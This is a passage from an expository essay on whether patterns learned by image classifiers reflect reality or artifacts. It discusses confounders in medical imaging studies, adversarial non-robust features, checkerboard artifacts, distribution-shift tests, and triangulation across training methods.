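The relabelling experiment shows that some patterns that look like noise to people are present in the distribution the images come from, and predict the label there. Four groups have now run the fixed-target version on CIFAR-10, with accuracies from 21.9 to 43.7 per cent. The size of the effect therefore varies considerably with the network and the perturbations, but every result is far above the 10 per cent expected by chance. Buckner concludes that overfitting can't be the whole explanation, and asks whether the patterns are real aspects of the things photographed or artifacts.

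The lowest of those accuracies comes from *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon, 2021), which investigates what the fragile patterns are. It distinguishes three types of feature. Type A features are robust and respond to things people recognise, such as the shape of a dog. Type B features are fragile and respond to small parts of those things, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. Type C features are also fragile, but respond to artifacts of the dataset unrelated to the animal.

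Springer and colleagues looked for type B using classifiers that should have learned only fragile features, because they were trained on fixed-target images. They tested these classifiers on images rebuilt to keep only what an adversarially trained model uses. The rebuilding removes the artifacts, so a classifier that relied purely on type C should do no better than chance. The classifiers scored between 21.8 and 24.4 per cent on images from nine ImageNet classes, where chance is about 11 per cent, and between 11.1 and 14.3 per cent on CIFAR-10, where chance is 10 per cent. The ImageNet result is fair evidence that some fragile features are linked to visible ones, but the CIFAR-10 result is weak. Neither result rules out type C, and Springer and colleagues note that one feature may respond to both kinds of pattern.

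Even a perfect score in the relabelling experiment would not rule out type C. Suppose most of the cat photographs in a collection came from cameras that leave a faint, regular grain in their pictures. An ordinary classifier would learn to use the grain, and a small perturbation could add it to a picture of a dog. A new classifier trained on the relabelled pictures would learn to associate the grain with the label "cat". This classifier would do well on the untouched test photographs because they came from the same cameras.

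## Tracing the regularity to how the data were collected or processed

A researcher who suspects that camera grain distinguishes the cat photographs can learn more by finding out which cameras took which pictures, who selected them and what software processed them than by collecting more pictures from the same cameras, which can't settle the question. Medical imaging offers detailed examples, because hospitals often record the machine, the date and the patient's details with each image.

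An investigator who wants to know whether a pattern comes from the equipment, the site or the processing can proceed as follows.

1. List the candidate confounders, such as the scanner, the hospital or the patient's age.
2. Try to predict the outcome from each candidate alone, without the image.
3. Test the model again among cases that share the candidate, such as patients from a single scanner.
4. Remove or alter parts of the input and see how the predictions change.

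### Two scanners

Suppose two scanners each supply 100 images. Scanner A serves a ward where 80 of the 100 patients are ill, and scanner B serves a clinic where 20 are. A model that responds only to the scanner gives every image from A a score of 0.8 and every image from B a score of 0.2. It labels a patient ill if the score is above 0.5.

The model correctly classifies the 80 ill patients scanned on A and the 80 healthy patients scanned on B, so its accuracy is 80 per cent. Its AUC is also 0.80. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of an ill and a healthy patient, the ill patient has the higher score in 6,400, and the two tie in 3,200, which count as half. New images from the same scanners would give much the same figures, so an ordinary held-out test would not reveal the problem.

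Within either scanner, though, every image has the same score, so every pair ties and the AUC is 0.5. Accuracy is misleading here, because the model labels everybody on scanner A as ill and is still right about 80 per cent of them. The model also fails wherever illness and scanner are unrelated. If the scanners supply equal numbers of images and the same proportion of patients is ill on each, accuracy falls to 50 per cent, whatever that proportion is.

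A model can also combine a confounder with something real. Suppose a real sign of the illness appears in 70 per cent of ill patients and 30 per cent of healthy ones, whichever scanner took the image. The sign alone has an AUC of 0.70. The best combination of sign and scanner reaches 0.86 overall, but only 0.70 within each scanner. Testing within each scanner therefore shows how well the model would perform without information about the scanner.

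The link between scanner and illness could have arisen in two ways. Hospitals may send their sickest patients to one machine, in which case even a perfectly random sample will contain the link. Or somebody may have assembled the dataset by taking ill patients from one hospital and healthy ones from another, in which case the link exists only in the dataset. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) calls these cases *world-induced* and *sampling-induced*, and illustrates them with a classifier that distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds. Waterbirds spend more time on water, so the background predicts the label in nature. A photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures predicts the label just in that collection. Better sampling would remove the correlation with the signature but not the one with the background.

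Either link can create a *shortcut*, a cue that solves the training task but is not what the task was meant to measure. The same survey notes that models tend to learn shortcuts when the relevant features are noisier than the irrelevant ones. This is common in X-rays, where a fracture may be a hairline while the scanner affects the whole image.

### Hip fractures

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues carried out most of this procedure in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables* (2018), using 23,602 hip X-rays, about 3 per cent of which showed a fracture. Their network detected fractures with an AUC of 0.78. They listed 19 candidates, of which five were facts about the patient, such as age and whether the patient had recently fallen, and 14 were about how the hospital handled the case, such as the scanner, the department and whether a doctor had marked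 the order as a priority.

Networks could predict all 19 variables from the X-ray at better than chance. They identified the scanner model with an AUC of 1.00, the brand with 0.98 and priority orders with 0.79. The hospital variables alone predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for the image alone. Adding the image to the hospital variables made no measurable difference.

Badgeley and colleagues then built *matched* test sets. For each fracture, they chose an X-ray without a fracture from a patient who was as similar as possible on the listed variables, so that those variables could no longer be used to predict fracture. They did not change the network.

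| Test set | AUC |
|---|---|
| All test images | 0.78 |
| One randomly chosen non-fracture image per fracture | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 |

The random selection shows that shrinking the test set did not by itself lower the model's performance. With full matching, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0.46 to 0.58, so the model may be doing no better than guessing.

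Matching can overcorrect. A doctor who strongly suspects a fracture is more likely to mark the order as a priority, so matching on priority selects healthy patients whose doctors suspected a fracture, which makes the test harder than ordinary practice. Yet when Badgeley and colleagues applied the same procedure to a hip-fracture network that Gale and colleagues had built, its AUC was 0.99 both before and after matching. They had fewer variables to match on, so the test was less severe, but the contrast still suggests that Gale's network responds to broken bone and the first network mostly to the circumstances of the scan.

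The same problem occurs with X-rays of other body parts. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, trained pneumonia networks on chest X-rays from American hospital systems and found that networks could identify both the hospital system and the department with extremely high accuracy. Venugopalan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues (2019), in *It's easy to fool yourself*, describe the problem beyond X-rays, in two biomedical models that performed well. Careful examination showed that one had benefited from systematic errors in how the data were generated and the other from a signal unrelated to its task.

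Hospital records rarely include some possible shortcuts, such as image sharpness. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* addresses this with classifiers that each respond to one named shortcut. If a classifier that responds only to sharpness can separate COVID-19 patients from others in a collection of chest X-rays, sharpness is a possible shortcut in that collection. Sharpness and contrast each separated the patients in COVIDx, an open collection that computer scientists assembled, but neither did in three collections that medical professionals curated.

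Researchers can use image generators to find possible confounders that nobody had thought to list. *Reconstruction of Patient-Specific Confounders in AI-based Radiologic Image Interpretation using Generative Pretraining* (2023) used synthetic chest X-rays to show which features, including signs of treatment, tended to accompany a disease. Three radiologists then looked for some of these features in 303 real X-rays and found them in a large proportion. Checking real X-rays matters because a generator could also produce features that don't occur in them.

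### Beans, beer and knees

Networks can predict things from an image that have no plausible connection to it, as Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*. They used knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, an American research project. The collection has more than 25,000 images of 4,789 patients from five clinical sites (Witherspoon, 2025, *Beer, beans, and medicine*). The patients had reported their eating and drinking habits when they enrolled. From the X-rays alone, a small standard network predicted who avoided refried beans with an AUC of 0.63 and who avoided beer with an AUC of 0.73.

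The result is easy to interpret because nobody expects a knee to show how a person feels about beans, so the information must have come from something else. If the network had predicted arthritis pain instead, a reader might have believed it had found a new sign in the bone.

The networks could have predicted diet indirectly in many ways. According to the news site ZME Science, they could identify the patient's sex from the knee X-rays with 98.7 per cent accuracy, the clinical site with 98.2 per cent and the patient's race with 92.1 per cent. They could also predict the machine's manufacturer and the year of the X-ray. In an earlier study of the same collection, *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) identified the site with over 95 per cent accuracy and found that patients and their outcomes differed significantly between sites. If diets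 also differed between sites, a network that could identify the site could predict diet without any information about food, just as the model in the two-scanner example predicts illness.

Some of these confounders come from the patients rather than the equipment. Sex, for example, affects the anatomy of the knee. If the men and women in the study drank beer at different rates, a network could predict beer-drinking from real anatomical differences between the sexes, even if every site used identical machines. Its success would not be evidence that the knee shows anything specific to beer-drinking.

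The team tried to remove the confounders, but Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer*, a statement from the researchers' own institution, describes the attempts as "only marginally successful". Health Imaging's *How AI 'cheating' could impact algorithm reliability* reports that when the team removed the influence of the manufacturer or the site, the networks picked up other subtle patterns instead. This is to be expected when many cues overlap, because training strengthens whichever cue reduces the error most, and if that cue is removed, the next best takes its place.

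Hill and colleagues caution that a network's ability to learn the year of an X-ray shows that the information is in the image, but not that the bean network used it. Showing that would require testing the bean network itself. The study is still a useful baseline for judging claims of discovery. A newly announced sign of disease with an AUC of 0.65 predicts disease about as well as the bean network predicted bean consumption from knee X-rays.

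### Race in chest X-rays

Nobody took the knee study's prediction seriously, but researchers have found it much harder to explain why networks can predict a patient's race from a chest X-ray. *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues, 2022) used patients' self-reported race and treated race as a social category rather than a biological one. Radiologists generally regard the task as impossible, yet networks did it with AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on X-rays, even when the training images came from one hospital system and the test images from another.

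Gichoya and colleagues listed candidate confounders and tried to predict race from them without the image.

| Predictor | Collection | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Body-mass index | CheXpert (Stanford) | 0.55 |
| Disease labels | MIMIC-CXR (Boston) | 0.61 |
| Age, sex, disease and body build together | Emory (Atlanta) | 0.65 |
| The chest X-ray | All three | 0.94 to 0.99 |

They then repeated the test within groups. The AUC was still between 0.92 and 0.99 among patients of similar body-mass index, and between 0.91 and 0.95 among patients whose X-rays showed no disease. Networks trained on images from a single machine or a single hospital also did well.

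Next they altered the images. When they clipped the brightest areas to remove information about bone density, the networks still predicted race, with AUCs of about 0.96 and 0.94 for Black patients in two collections. In most cases, networks did almost as well with one ninth of the image as with all of it. They could also predict race from images put through a high-pass filter, which keeps fine detail and discards broad shapes, even though the radiologists on the team could not recognise the filtered images as X-rays. Performance was above chance even at a resolution of 4 × 4 pixels.

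Adding noise did reduce the AUC, to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. A network trained on data with equal disease distributions scored 0.75, which is harder to reconcile with the conclusion that disease plays little part. But balancing a dataset often means discarding images, so a smaller training set might explain some of that drop.

The filtering and cropping experiments show that the information is spread throughout the image, but not whether it comes from the patient's body or from the way staff took the picture. A machine's exposure setting affects every part of an image, so its traces would also remain after cropping.

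The abstract nevertheless concludes that the networks' ability is "not due to proxies or imaging-related surrogate covariates for race". The examples it gives are body-mass index, disease distribution and breast density, all facts about patients. The evidence against imaging practices as the explanation was weaker. It relied on results from other hospitals and from single machines, and on two of the collections coming from places where all patients had been through the same process, "presumably independently of race". Testing at another hospital can rule out a quirk of one site, but not a practice that many hospitals share. If staff at all of them more often X-rayed patients of one race lying down, a network could use the patient's position to predict race at every hospital.

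### Pixel counts, camera angles and cropping

Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether a model needs to see the body's structure to identify a patient's race. They reduced each of 298,827 chest X-rays to a list giving the percentage of its pixels at each shade of grey. Shuffling the pixels would not change the list, so it doesn't record the shape or position of the ribs, lungs or heart. A model built from decision trees and given only these lists still distinguished Black patients from others with an AUC of 0.77.

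Shades of grey depend on how much tissue the X-rays pass through and on how the operator sets the machine. Burns and colleagues therefore also analysed the images by scanner model, exposure and voltage, as well as by body-mass index, age and sex. Their result reduces the need for a purely anatomical explanation but does not rule one out. Their figure of 0.77 is also well below the 0.97 or so that networks reach with the complete image.

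Lotter's *Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (*Nature Communications*, 2024) gives more direct evidence about imaging practices. According to Sutariya and Petersen's *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), it shows that technical recording parameters, such as the direction from which staff took the x-ray, contribute heavily to race detection. Lotter also reports that accounting for these factors reduces underdiagnosis bias, the tendency of models to miss disease more often in some groups than in others.

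Part of the original exclusion still holds. Body-mass index, disease labels, age and sex, at least as hospitals record them, are far too weak to explain AUCs above 0.95, and the peculiarities of one hospital can't be the whole explanation. But we can no longer claim that imaging-related proxies play no part, or presume that staff took the images independently of race. The view could contribute a lot and still leave much of the effect unexplained, so the effect isn't necessarily all an artifact of imaging. Gichoya and colleagues could not isolate any image feature that carried the information, and the later studies narrow the question but don't settle it.

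Sutariya and Petersen tested whether simple preprocessing could reduce the racial information in a diagnostic model. They trained a network to recognise diseases, froze it, and trained a small classifier to predict race from the network's internal activity. The resulting AUCs are much lower than those of Gichoya and colleagues because they measure how much racial information a network keeps when its task is diagnosis. The training images came from MIMIC-CXR, and the "other hospital" columns give results on CheXpert.

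| Preprocessing | Race, same hospital | Race, other hospital | Disease, same hospital | Disease, other hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.639 | 0.623 | 0.764 | 0.742 |
| Blacking out everything beyond the lung area | 0.630 | 0.566 | 0.759 | 0.696 |
| Cropping to a box around the lungs | 0.641 | 0.593 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| Evening out local contrast | 0.642 | 0.624 | 0.765 | 0.738 |

Sutariya and Petersen recommend cropping because it lowered the race score at the other hospital with little harm to diagnosis. But the score fell by only 0.03, and cropping made no difference at the original hospital. If the racial information had come mainly from the edges of the picture, cropping should have lowered the score at both. Blacking out the surroundings lowered the score further but made diagnosis worse, and the sharp edge of the mask is itself a new pattern that a network can exploit.

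Neither experiment shows whether the disease network uses the racial information when it makes a diagnosis.

### Adding one disease at a time

Removing part of an image often removes several things at once, so adding one thing can be a clearer test. If a network's pneumonia score responds to pneumonia, the score should rise when an editor adds pneumonia to an image of healthy lungs, and should not change when the editor adds a hernia.

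Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *RoentMod*, built such an editor for chest X-rays from an existing image generator. The program takes a real X-ray and a short description of a disease, and returns the same X-ray with the disease added. Two radiologists judged about 93 per cent of 800 edited images realistic. The requested finding was present in 89 to 99 per cent of images for six diseases, but in only 76 per cent for emphysema and 70 per cent for lung nodules, so the team dropped those two.

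The team then took X-rays with no findings, added one disease to each, and recorded how far every disease score moved in four existing models. They measured each shift as a change in the score's percentile rank among the model's scores. All four models failed the test. Adding fluid in the lungs, for example, changed the predictions for hernia. In Ark+, the least affected model, adding a lung mass still raised all the disease scores by 20 to 58 percentile points. In another model, ElixrB, the scores for pneumonia and for fluid in the lungs rose by 58 to 75 points.

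Cooke and colleagues conclude that the models treat any sign of disease as evidence for every other disease, because sick patients often have several. But some of the shifts occur because the editor changed more than it was asked to. When asked to add fluid in the lungs, it also enlarged the heart in 92 per cent of images, and it did the same in 35 to 50 per cent of images for the other diseases. A model that then detects an enlarged heart is correct. The editor learned from real X-rays in which these conditions occur together, so its edits contain some of the correlations that the test is supposed to separate. This doesn't explain the shifts for hernia, which has no such connection with fluid in the lungs.

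The researchers acknowledge that the editor may leave traces that a network can detect but radiologists can't, and this doubt is harder to dismiss. A useful control is to pass an image through the editor without adding any disease and check that the scores don't change.

A retraining experiment gives some independent support. Cooke and colleagues trained a new model on real X-rays together with versions edited so that one disease predicted the others less reliably. They compared it with a model trained only on real X-rays from the same collection, and tested both on unedited images so that traces left by the editor could not help. Adding the edited X-rays raised the AUC for hernia from 0.82 to 0.92 in the collection used for training, and from 0.78 to 0.90 in a Spanish collection that was not used to train the model or the editor. The AUC for lung masses in the Spanish collection fell slightly.

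The fix also made the new model tend to underestimate a disease when another was present. Each edited image contained exactly one added disease, so the researchers had replaced one regularity in the training data with another that also does not hold among patients.

### Patterns made by the network

Scanners and hospitals introduce some artifacts into the data before training. Others come from the learning method, and Buckner argues that researchers urgently need a systematic theory of these. Without one, a scientist who finds a useful but inscrutable feature in, for example, protein data has no general way to tell whether it reflects the proteins or is an artifact of the network.

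Images made by neural networks often have a faint checkerboard pattern, most visible in strong colours. *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts* (Odena, Dumoulin and Olah, 2016) traces this pattern to the way the networks enlarge images. An image generator starts from a small, coarse picture and enlarges it in stages. In a common method called *deconvolution*, each point of the small picture paints a patch of the larger one. In a single row where each point paints three pixels and each patch starts two pixels after the last one, the first point paints pixels 1, 2 and 3, the next paints 3, 4 and 5, and the next paints 5, 6 and 7. Pixels 3 and 5 are therefore painted twice, while pixels 2, 4 and 6 are painted once.

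In a full image, the same unevenness occurs across and down, and the two effects multiply, so some pixels receive four contributions, some two and some one, in a regular grid. This happens whenever the patch width is not a multiple of the spacing. A network could in principle learn to compensate, but complete compensation is difficult in practice. Even when the patches overlap evenly, training can produce a similar, though usually milder, pattern.

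Several observations support this explanation. The grid appears in the output of an untrained network with random settings, so it can't be a feature of the data. Its scale depends on which layers use deconvolution. When only the last layer uses it, the grid is fine, and when the last two layers use it, a coarser grid appears as well. Odena and colleagues replaced deconvolution with a method that first enlarges the picture by copying neighbouring pixels and then applies an ordinary filter. The checkerboard disappeared, both in image generators and in networks that repaint photographs in an artist's style.

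The same arithmetic may matter for classifiers, which don't produce images. To find out how each pixel affects a classifier's output, a researcher works backwards through the network, and that calculation includes a deconvolution. Some pixels can therefore seem far more influential than their neighbours for reasons unrelated to the picture. Goodfellow and colleagues' adversarial perturbations come from this kind of calculation. Odena and colleagues suggest that the uneven influence might make adversarial examples worse, but they did not test the idea. If they are right, some of the classifier's fragility to these examples would come from the network's design rather than from the photographs.

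The checkerboard was in some ways easier to trace than the pattern that lets a network distinguish one knee clinic from another. People could see the checkerboard, the suspected cause predicted its form, and the researchers could switch that cause off. The clinic pattern is invisible to people, and removing one of its possible causes leaves the others in place.

### When the search finds nothing

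Finding a confounder is often decisive, because one can match on it or remove it and see the model's performance fall. Failing to find one is much weaker evidence that none exists, partly because a search covers only the candidates that somebody listed and recorded. The race study carefully tested body-mass index and disease, but a major contributor turned out to be the view.

Confounders that are weak individually can also be strong together. Disease labels predicted race with an AUC of only 0.61, compared with 0.97. But about 45 independent confounders of that strength, each with normally distributed scatter, would together reach 0.97, because the separation between two groups, measured in standard deviations, grows with the square root of the number of such confounders. Each would look harmless if tested alone. Gichoya and colleagues did test a combination, and they allow that a larger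 combination of features could be partly responsible for their result.

Automated detection tools can also miss shortcuts or report ones that don't exist. In *ShortKit-ML*, Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) tested 12 detection methods on artificial data with planted shortcuts of known strength. Three methods reported a shortcut every time, even when there was none. Four never reported one, however strong it was, because they depend on information about training or predictions that the artificial data lacked. Requiring at least seven methods to agree eliminated the false alarms. But when the planted shortcut was weak, shifting the affected measurements by a fifth of a standard deviation, only five methods reported it, so this rule missed it.

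A researcher can estimate how often a search would find a confounder by adding known marks to the images, such as a slight change of contrast in those of most ill patients, and counting how many the search finds. The higher this detection rate, the more a search that finds nothing lowers the probability of a confounder. Suppose the researcher initially thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a confounder explains the result, and the search never raises a false alarm. If the search would find an existing confounder 40 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers that probability to about 38 per cent. If it would find one 95 per cent of the time, finding nothing lowers the probability to about 5 per cent. The estimated detection rate applies only to confounders that resemble the added marks.

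## Testing it under changed conditions and with other learning methods

Two other tests can expose an artifact even when nobody has listed its cause. A researcher can change the conditions in which the data arise and check whether the pattern still predicts the outcome. The researcher can also train models in quite different ways and check whether they use the pattern too.

If the texture at the edge of the lung comes from pneumonia, it should keep predicting pneumonia after the hospital buys a new X-ray machine, because the disease doesn't depend on the machine. If the texture is in the images, and not a by-product of one way of training, learning methods with different weaknesses should also be able to find it. Both arguments have exceptions, so a pass or a failure can be strong evidence or almost none, depending on which conditions and methods the researcher picks.

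### Corrupted medical images

Engineers call a difference between the conditions of training and those of testing a *distribution shift*. Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, used artificial shifts to study non-robust features, the predictive patterns that a tiny, deliberately chosen change can reverse. They took five collections of small medical images: tissue slides (PathMNIST), retinal scans (OctMNIST), chest X-rays (PneumoniaMNIST), CT slices of organs (OrganSMNIST) and breast ultrasound (BreastMNIST). For each collection they trained three classifiers:

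- one on the ordinary images, free to use any pattern;
- one by adversarial training, which discourages the use of non-robust features;
- one on perturbed images with random new labels, as in the relabelling experiment, so that it had little except non-robust features to learn from.

They tested all three on ordinary images and on copies altered by noise, blur, contrast changes, JPEG compression and similar corruptions. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages each class's accuracy so that a common class doesn't dominate the score.

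Non-robust features alone were enough for 59.24 per cent on PathMNIST, where guessing gives 11 per cent, and for 81.62 per cent on PneumoniaMNIST, where guessing gives 50. Some of this may come from the faint traces of visible features that Goh detected in the random-target version of the experiment. The other two classifiers showed a trade-off:

| | Ordinary images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|
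| PathMNIST, any features | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| PathMNIST, non-robust features discouraged | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| OctMNIST, any features | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| OctMNIST, non-robust features discouraged | 72.60% | 60.90% |

OctMNIST has four classes, so an accuracy of 27.72 per cent is barely better than guessing. The exception was PneumoniaMNIST, where adversarial training did not give the best result on corrupted images and the classifier that had learned only from non-robust features still did well on them.

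Blurring a tissue slide removes fine detail whether the detail comes from the cells or from the scanner, so the patterns that failed were not necessarily artifacts. A pathologist can't judge the fine structure of a cell nucleus on an out-of-focus slide either. Adversarial training also teaches a network to ignore small changes to pixels, and added noise is one such change, so some of its advantage is unsurprising. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that their corruptions are artificial and say that images from independent sources would be a useful further test. They also note that training on altered images might have narrowed the gap.

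### Easy to reverse, but not always fragile

A pattern that an adversary can easily reverse may still survive ordinary disturbances, which makes the PneumoniaMNIST result less surprising. For example, the average of 400 pixels described earlier has a mean of 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. An adversary can cut its accuracy from 97.7 to 2.3 per cent by shifting every pixel by 0.2.

Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to each pixel lowers accuracy only to 97.5 per cent, because the noise mostly cancels out in the average.

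Suppose instead that a new machine raises every pixel by 0.2. Nearly every image now has a positive average, so if the classes are of equal size, accuracy drops to about 51 per cent. The AUC stays at 0.998, because every score rises by the same amount and the ranking doesn't change. The pattern still predicts the class, and the engineers only need to move the cut-off. Anyone who reports only accuracy after a shift can mistake a badly placed cut-off for a regularity that has disappeared. Mouton and colleagues also calculated AUCs and found the same overall trends, so misplaced cut-offs are probably not the main reason for their results.

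### Real regularities that fail and artifacts that pass

A real regularity may hold only under some conditions. Waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do, but a classifier that identifies them by the background will fail at a zoo. Fever is a sign of infection, but a poor guide in patients who have just taken paracetamol. Each failure shows where the sign is unreliable, and someone who knows why it failed can still use it elsewhere.

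An artifact will pass any test that leaves its cause in place. The corrupted X-rays in Mouton and colleagues' experiment show the same patients at the same hospitals as the originals. If the staff X-rayed the sickest patients lying down, a network could still detect their position in a blurred or noisy copy. Good performance on the corrupted PneumoniaMNIST images therefore shows that the learned patterns withstand noise and blur, but it isn't evidence that they have anything to do with lungs.

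### Triangulation

Changing the learning method instead of the conditions is a form of triangulation, which Buckner borrows from sociology. Sociologists often have several ways to study a question, but none trustworthy enough to check the others against. Suppose they want to know whether people in a town are drinking more. People understate their drinking in interviews, while shop records include visitors' purchases and miss home brew. If both sources show an increase, a growing willingness to admit to drinking can't be the whole explanation, because it would not affect the shop records.

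The American sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois used several methods to study the same question, and Heesen, Bright and Zucker use voting theory to defend this practice for scientists who are unsure which of their methods is best. Suppose three methods each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 70 per cent of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the majority answer is right 78.4 per cent of the time. If all three always err on the same questions, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time, the same as one method alone. Responding to an objection from Hudson, Heesen and colleagues say that their defence doesn't rely on the methods being independent, but the size of the benefit does depend on how far the errors overlap.

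When the methods disagree, Trpin recommends in *Against methodological gambling* that scientists withhold judgement, whereas Heesen and colleagues' approach would require them to gamble.

Philosophers have also questioned the principle that more varied evidence confirms a hypothesis more strongly. *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis* calls the principle at best a rule of thumb because it has so many exceptions. For instance, if we doubt that an instrument works at all, several consistent results from it can reassure us more than one result from each of two doubtful instruments. Kuorikoski and Marchionni (2023), in *Evidential Variety and Mixed-Methods Research in Social Science*, argue that variety of evidence matters, not variety of data or methods. By that standard, agreement between two networks with different numbers of layers adds little evidence if the same flaw in the images would mislead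 both.

### Four ways to train on the same features

Li, Wang and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) that a truly useful feature should help networks that learn in different ways. They compared four training methods.

- *Supervised learning* trains a network to predict the labels that people gave the images.
- *Contrastive learning* uses no labels. It makes altered copies of each picture, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and trains the network to respond similarly to copies of the same picture and differently to other pictures.
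- *Masked image modelling* hides parts of each picture and trains the network to fill them in.
- *Diffusion* adds noise to each picture and trains the network to remove it.

To isolate the features, they used a supervised classifier, as Ilyas and colleagues had. They adjusted unrelated pictures so that the classifier's internal activity matched its activity on labelled pictures, then copied the labels across. An ordinary classifier produced a set of images with non-robust features, and an adversarially trained one produced a set with robust features. They trained networks on each set by all four methods, froze the networks, and used the labels to fit a simple linear classifier to their internal activity. They then measured accuracy on ordinary test images.

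Some methods do worse than others even on ordinary images, so Li and colleagues divided each accuracy by the accuracy that the same method reached after training on the originals. If a method scores 80 per cent with the original images and 40 per cent with the extracted features, the *relative usefulness* of those features is 0.5. The overall score for a set of features $g$ is its worst result across the methods $T$:

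$$\text{score}(g) = \min_{T} \frac{\text{accuracy of } T \text{ trained on } g}{\text{accuracy of } T \text{ trained on the original images}}.$$

| | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Robust features | 0.791 | 0.672 |
| Non-robust features | 0.307 | 0.134 |

The last figure should be lower, since the same results include a relative usefulness of 0.074 for contrastive learning on Tiny-ImageNet. The same non-robust features reached 0.645 with supervised learning. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training and capture little about what the pictures show.

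They also tested whether perturbations calculated for one network would fool others. Perturbations carried over well between supervised networks of different designs but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. However, they could still carry over between training methods to some extent. In one test on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.5 per cent without an attack and 70.3 per cent when the perturbations targeted the contrastive training objective. When the researchers left out the image alterations and the extra layer that contrastive training uses, accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent. A simpler attack, which only pushed the network's internal activity away from its original state, reduced accuracy to 33.2 per cent. A direct attack on the classification task reduced it to 0.8 per cent.

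### How much of the result is built in?

The extraction keeps whatever a supervised classifier responds to, which gives supervised learning an advantage. Li and colleagues partly addressed this by also extracting non-robust features from the other three methods. The table gives each method's accuracy after training on each set. Guessing would give about 10 per cent.

| Source of the features | Supervised | Contrastive | Masked | Diffusion |
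|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | 18.7% | 60.0% | 10.1% | 13.7% |
| Masked | 12.0% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 15.5% |
| Diffusion | 14.1% | 14.1% | 18.1% | 31.1% |

Each set worked best for the method it came from, although the masked features were almost as useful to contrastive learning. The experiment therefore isn't biased against supervised learning in particular. The pattern in the table could mean either that each method creates its own artifacts, or that photographs contain many fragile regularities and each method picks up a different selection of them. In either case, extracting features from a single method favours that method.

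The way the researchers made the images creates a further difficulty. They let the robust images change without limit, so these resemble the target class. They let the non-robust images change only very slightly, so each still shows the unrelated picture it started from, and its label matches only a faint pattern over that picture. Supervised training rewards a network for finding this pattern, because nothing else predicts the label. The other three methods use no labels, so they do little to make a network keep it. Contrastive learning even trains the network to ignore small changes of colour. Once the network has discarded the pattern, no linear classifier can recover it. A low score could therefore mean that the pattern was too faint for the method to retain, even if it does indicate the class.

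Even the low scores can mean accuracy well above chance. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes, so guessing would be right 0.5 per cent of the time. If a method reached 40 per cent accuracy with the original images, a relative usefulness of 0.134 would mean an accuracy of 5.4 per cent, more than ten times the rate of guessing.

As a control, researchers could take a feature they know is real, such as an animal's outline, make it as faint as the non-robust patterns, and lay it over unrelated pictures. If contrastive and masked training also fail to learn the faint outline, their failure to learn a non-robust feature is weak evidence about whether that feature is real.

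Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, follow up on Li and colleagues' work but don't repeat the test. They attacked seven networks trained without labels and one supervised network, and all eight were vulnerable. On ImageNet, the attacks lowered the supervised network's accuracy from 76.1 to 34.5 per cent, and that of the most robust of the other seven from 74.6 to 40.5 per cent. The differences shrank when the researchers retrained the whole network for a new task. So methods that learn without labels also depend on fragile patterns, though this study can't show whether these are the same ones that supervised networks depend on.

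Li and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that different training methods mostly rely on different fragile patterns. Those learned through supervised training still predict the label in unaltered photographs, as Ilyas and colleagues found. The experiment leaves open whether any of the patterns, supervised or not, indicate something real, because a feature can be real even if only one kind of observer can see it. Birds, for example, see contrasts in plumage that most people don't.

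### When separately trained models agree

Some researchers instead treat agreement between models as a sign that the models have found something real. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the *Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which holds that networks' internal representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality as the networks grow. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) reviews evidence of similar representations in networks trained on different datasets, for different objectives, and on images or text, but adds that the apparent convergence depends crucially on how one measures similarity.

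*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) gives two reasons why the usual measures of similarity between networks run too high. First, the popular measure centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the overall pattern of similarities among a set of inputs in two networks and gives a score from 0 to 1. The score tends to be above zero even for unrelated networks, and it rises as the networks' width (how many numbers they use to represent each input) grows relative to the number of inputs. Second, researchers tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, so deeper networks have more chances of getting a high score by luck.

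To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs, so that one network's response to a photograph is paired with the other's response to the wrong caption. Any similarity that remains is due to chance. They repeat this many times, searching for the best pair of layers each time, and find the threshold $\tau$ that chance exceeds only about 5 per cent of the time. For a measure with a maximum of 1, the corrected score is

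$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s - \tau}{1 - \tau},\ 0\right).$$

With a threshold of 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes 0.2, and a raw score of 0.45 becomes 0.

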